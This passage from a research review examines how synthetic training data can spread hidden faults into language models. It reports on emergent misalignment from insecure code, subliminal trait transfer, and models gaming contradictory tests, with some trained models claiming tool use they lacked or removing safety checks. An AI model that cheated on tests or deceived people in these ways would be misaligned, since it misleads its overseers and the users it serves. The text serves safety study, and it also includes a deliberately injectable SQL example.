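$$o_{t+1} = c\,\frac{a}{b}\,o_t$$

Accuracy rises if a/b is greater than 1/c and falls if it is smaller. When c = 0.8, a/b must be above 1.25 for accuracy to rise. The table shows how accuracy changes for a model that starts with 58% right answers.

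| Check | a/b | Right answers after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 31% |
| Weak | 1.2 | 53% |
| Better | 1.5 | 77% |

This is an illustration, not the theory in *Beyond Model Collapse*. It assumes the check stays equally good, but b may rise from round to round if the model learns the mistakes that its own tests accept.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested Self-Instruct and several other methods over five rounds of training. They began with verified human data. In each round, a model generated new tasks and GPT-5-mini checked the answers. The researchers then added the task-answer pairs to the existing data and trained the original model again on all of it. Their own method, KITE, looks for skills on which the model is weak and writes tasks for them. It keeps tasks that lead the model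 to several plausible answers, since these are likely to be neither too easy nor far too hard. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct data | With KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
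| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

None of the models collapsed, but after five rounds of Self-Instruct data, all five scored slightly lower than with human data alone, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. GPT-5-mini checked the answers for every method, so KITE's advantage must come mainly from its choice of tasks. The experiment had no version without the check, so it doesn't test how much the check did to prevent collapse. Keeping the human data in every round also guards against collapse, and GPT-5-mini adds knowledge that the trained models lack.

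The average scores do not show that some skills got worse. In a separate analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, training on accumulated generated data improved several skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, and weakened others, including algebra and scheduling. A model writes more tasks of the kind it already handles well, and checking the answers does not correct this imbalance. When Luo, Huang and colleagues removed KITE's step for finding weak skills, the same model's average fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its score before training.

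## Faults that remain in answers that pass the checks

A correct answer can still teach a model something its developers don't want, because a test covers only the property it tests. Here is an invented example, a function that looks up a customer in a database:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
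```

A function that looks up customers by name passes a unit test that searches for "Ann". But it pastes the name straight into a database command, so someone can enter text that alters the command and read every customer's record. Tests with ordinary names don't reveal this flaw, and requiring full branch coverage doesn't help because the function has no branches.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside programming

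In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training on insecure code can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The users didn't ask for insecure code and the answers didn't warn about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, in the follow-up study *Conditional misalignment*). The trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

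The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found a rate of about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control data sets.

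| Data set | What the user asks for | Answer | Broad misalignment in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The educational control is more revealing for anyone who checks data by running it, because its answers are identical to the insecure ones and a unit test would give the same result for both. Only the instructions differ, but that can make training on the same answer change the model differently. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, measured this in a Qwen code model and found that the gradients from the insecure and educational pairs were often unrelated or even opposed.

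Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the training task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early mostly prevented the spread to other subjects. The models still learn to write insecure code, though, because that was the training task.

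Real training data would contain insecure code mixed with harmless material, so Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on a mix of the insecure pairs and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the eight questions from the original study, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction, at any mixture up to 90% insecure code | With it, 20% insecure code | With it, 90% insecure code |
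|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Diluting the insecure code almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, but not on questions that looked like the training data. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The educational data had a similar hidden effect on GPT-4.1. When the test questions had an educational framing, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. A developer who tests a model with general questions could easily miss this misalignment.

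### Deliberately wrong answers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with wrong answers, though a good check would remove those. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers.

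In every field, training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment, whether the errors were obvious or subtle, and training on correct answers did not. The subtle errors did slightly more harm. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

The researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000, to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. It appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong or when 75% of the code answers were insecure. The code figure is more relevant to faults that pass functional tests, since those tests can remove wrong programs but not most insecure ones.

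An imperfect check could therefore help a good deal with wrong advice. One that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would cut a 25% share of wrong answers to about 7%. But 25% isn't a safe limit. An internal signal that the researchers associate with misalignment was already stronger at 5% bad data, before the model's answers had changed. Which bad examples remain also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a harmful data set led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to 20%.

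The effect was surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but was less effective at stopping the model from writing insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that such a repair can leave some misalignment behind. They trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 helpful conversations, which nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python formatting instruction added, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher than without it. That is small, but the rate for GPT-4o before any fine-tuning was zero. Results were consistent when they used Alpaca data for the repair.

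There are two main explanations for why the effects of narrow training spread. Giordani thinks it wears away the model's earlier alignment training. In his tests, the misaligned Qwen model gave a harmful sentence about the same probability as the model before instruction tuning did, while the instruction-tuned version gave it a much lower one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues think narrow training strengthens a "persona", a character the model learned from its original training text. They found an internal feature that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

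The persona explanation has stronger support, because the researchers changed the feature directly and saw the behaviour change. They also got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole cause. Both processes could still contribute.

### Traits that pass from the teacher to the student

In the experiments so far, a careful reader could find the fault in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues describe traits that pass through data with no visible sign of them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

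1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A program removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues also found that students could pick up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. Such data contains no wrong or harmful content for a filter to catch.

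The effect depends mainly on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A preference for owls passed from one copy of a model to another, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Let θ be the weights of the shared starting model (the numbers that training adjusts), and let θ + Δ be the teacher's weights after a small change, such as training to love cats. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

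$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\,\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer JΔ and the result doesn't follow. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear, since the student may move only slightly in the relevant direction.

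*Beyond Owls*, by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), has the experiment closest to ordinary instruction data. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in phrases and had it answer 11,000 Alpaca instructions. They removed everything with words related to counting letters or spelling, then trained student models on the remaining answers. The table gives the students' accuracy at counting letters.

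| What the student trained on | Qwen student | Nemotron student |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Alpaca answers from the original Qwen model | 26.6% | 9.3% |
| Alpaca answers from the letter-counting Qwen model | 44.1% | 9.5% |

The student that shared its teacher's starting model improved by 16.8 points, but the Nemotron student didn't. The Qwen student reached 59.8% when the researchers adjusted only certain layers in both the teacher and the student. This skill is harmless, but a correctness check would also have accepted the answers if the teacher had learned something harmful.

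A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's preference even if the two don't share a starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. When student and teacher came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that number lists did not transfer animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

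The student's access to the teacher also matters. Instruction tuning uses only the text the teacher wrote, but some developers also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model when the student was trained on these probabilities too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment could pass to a student even when the student wrote all its own training text and the teacher supplied only the probabilities.

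Subliminal learning from text can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The trained model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the standard opening instruction used in training, and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues found the effect with full training, though in a much smaller model. Rewriting the text doesn't reliably prevent the effect. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing.

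A model that trains on its own data meets the main condition exactly. If the model stays the same between generating the data and training on it, Δ is zero and there is no new trait to pass on. Accordingly, the Qwen student trained on the original model's Alpaca answers stayed at about the same accuracy. But this training does not push the model away from the dispositions it already has, even if every answer is correct.

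The risk is greater when a modified copy of the student writes the data. Suppose developers fine-tune a model, have it generate answers, check them, and then train the original model on them. Any side effect of the first fine-tuning could pass to the original model through the data. Alpaca should be much less exposed to this hidden transfer, because text-davinci-003 wrote the data and the student was a different model, LLaMA. LLaMA could still copy any habits visible in the text.

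### Tests that contradict the instruction

A faulty test can also contradict the instruction, as in the SelfCodeAlign task about counting substrings, so that only a wrong answer passes.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models satisfy the tests at the expense of the instruction. They altered the tests of existing programming problems to conflict with the written descriptions, and told the models to give priority to the descriptions. A model that passes must therefore have violated the description.

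GPT-5 did this in 76% of tasks from large software projects when one expected result was wrong, and in 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short contest-style problems with one wrong result, the rate was 2.9%. These figures are for models from 2025 that could see the tests and try again after failing. In SelfCodeAlign, by contrast, the model writes each answer before its tests.

Even a low pass rate matters when a filter draws several answers and keeps one that passes. If each independent run has a 2.9% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 25%.

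On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On larger projects, a similar instruction lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%, but letting the model flag the task for a person lowered it to 9%. Someone generating training data could use these explanations and flags to find tests that need repair.

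ImpossibleBench measures models' behaviour without training them, so it doesn't show whether contradictory tasks teach models to cheat. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who showed that a check that rewards cheating can teach it. They studied an o3-mini model trained on programming by reinforcement learning, with a grader that missed tampering with the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while a model trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

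They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 solutions that cheated on their tests. Neither cheating model gave misaligned answers in the main evaluation, but both became more likely to claim they had used tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks. Training on cheating solutions therefore led to other kinds of deception, but not to the openly malicious behaviour that training on insecure code produced.

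These models learned from examples of successful cheating. A program in generated data may instead pass a faulty test because the model that wrote it misread the task. Training on such pairs of tasks and programs could teach a model to follow examples over stated rules, but the experiments above don't test this.

Removing visible cheating from a teacher model's answers may not be enough if the teacher tends to cheat. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues made a Qwen model cheat at a computer chess game, then trained copies of the original model on number lists written by the cheating model, using the cheating model's token probabilities. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original. Askin and colleagues cite a case from commercial model development in which filtering out episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed.

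### How closely this resembles ordinary generated data

The data sets that caused emergent misalignment are much more uniform than ordinary Self-Instruct or Evol-Instruct data. Every answer in the insecure code set has the same kind of fault, and the wrong advice from GPT-4o is deliberate. Self-Instruct's mistakes are mostly accidents, such as a wrong sum or a missing input. It would therefore be misleading to compare the 46% of its data points that may have problems with the 25% threshold for health advice.

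Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also tested accidental errors. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed functions from real software projects and on people's incorrect mathematics solutions. Some models then gave misaligned answers, but their writing was also garbled, and models trained on good human data gave misaligned answers nearly as often. Models that still wrote coherently gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. This is the best evidence that ordinary mistakes don't usually have the same effect, though people made these mistakes, and a language model's mistakes may follow more regular patterns.

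*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a more realistic design that inserts harmful examples into two existing instruction-tuning collections at set proportions. The harmful examples are still added deliberately, so the result resembles sabotaged data more than data with ordinary mistakes.

The subliminal learning experiments are closer in form, since one used real Alpaca instructions and ordinary training on the answers. But the researchers had first given the teacher 39,600 examples of letter counting to create a strong, measurable trait. They say they haven't established how much the effect matters in commercial training, where data sets are larger and more varied.
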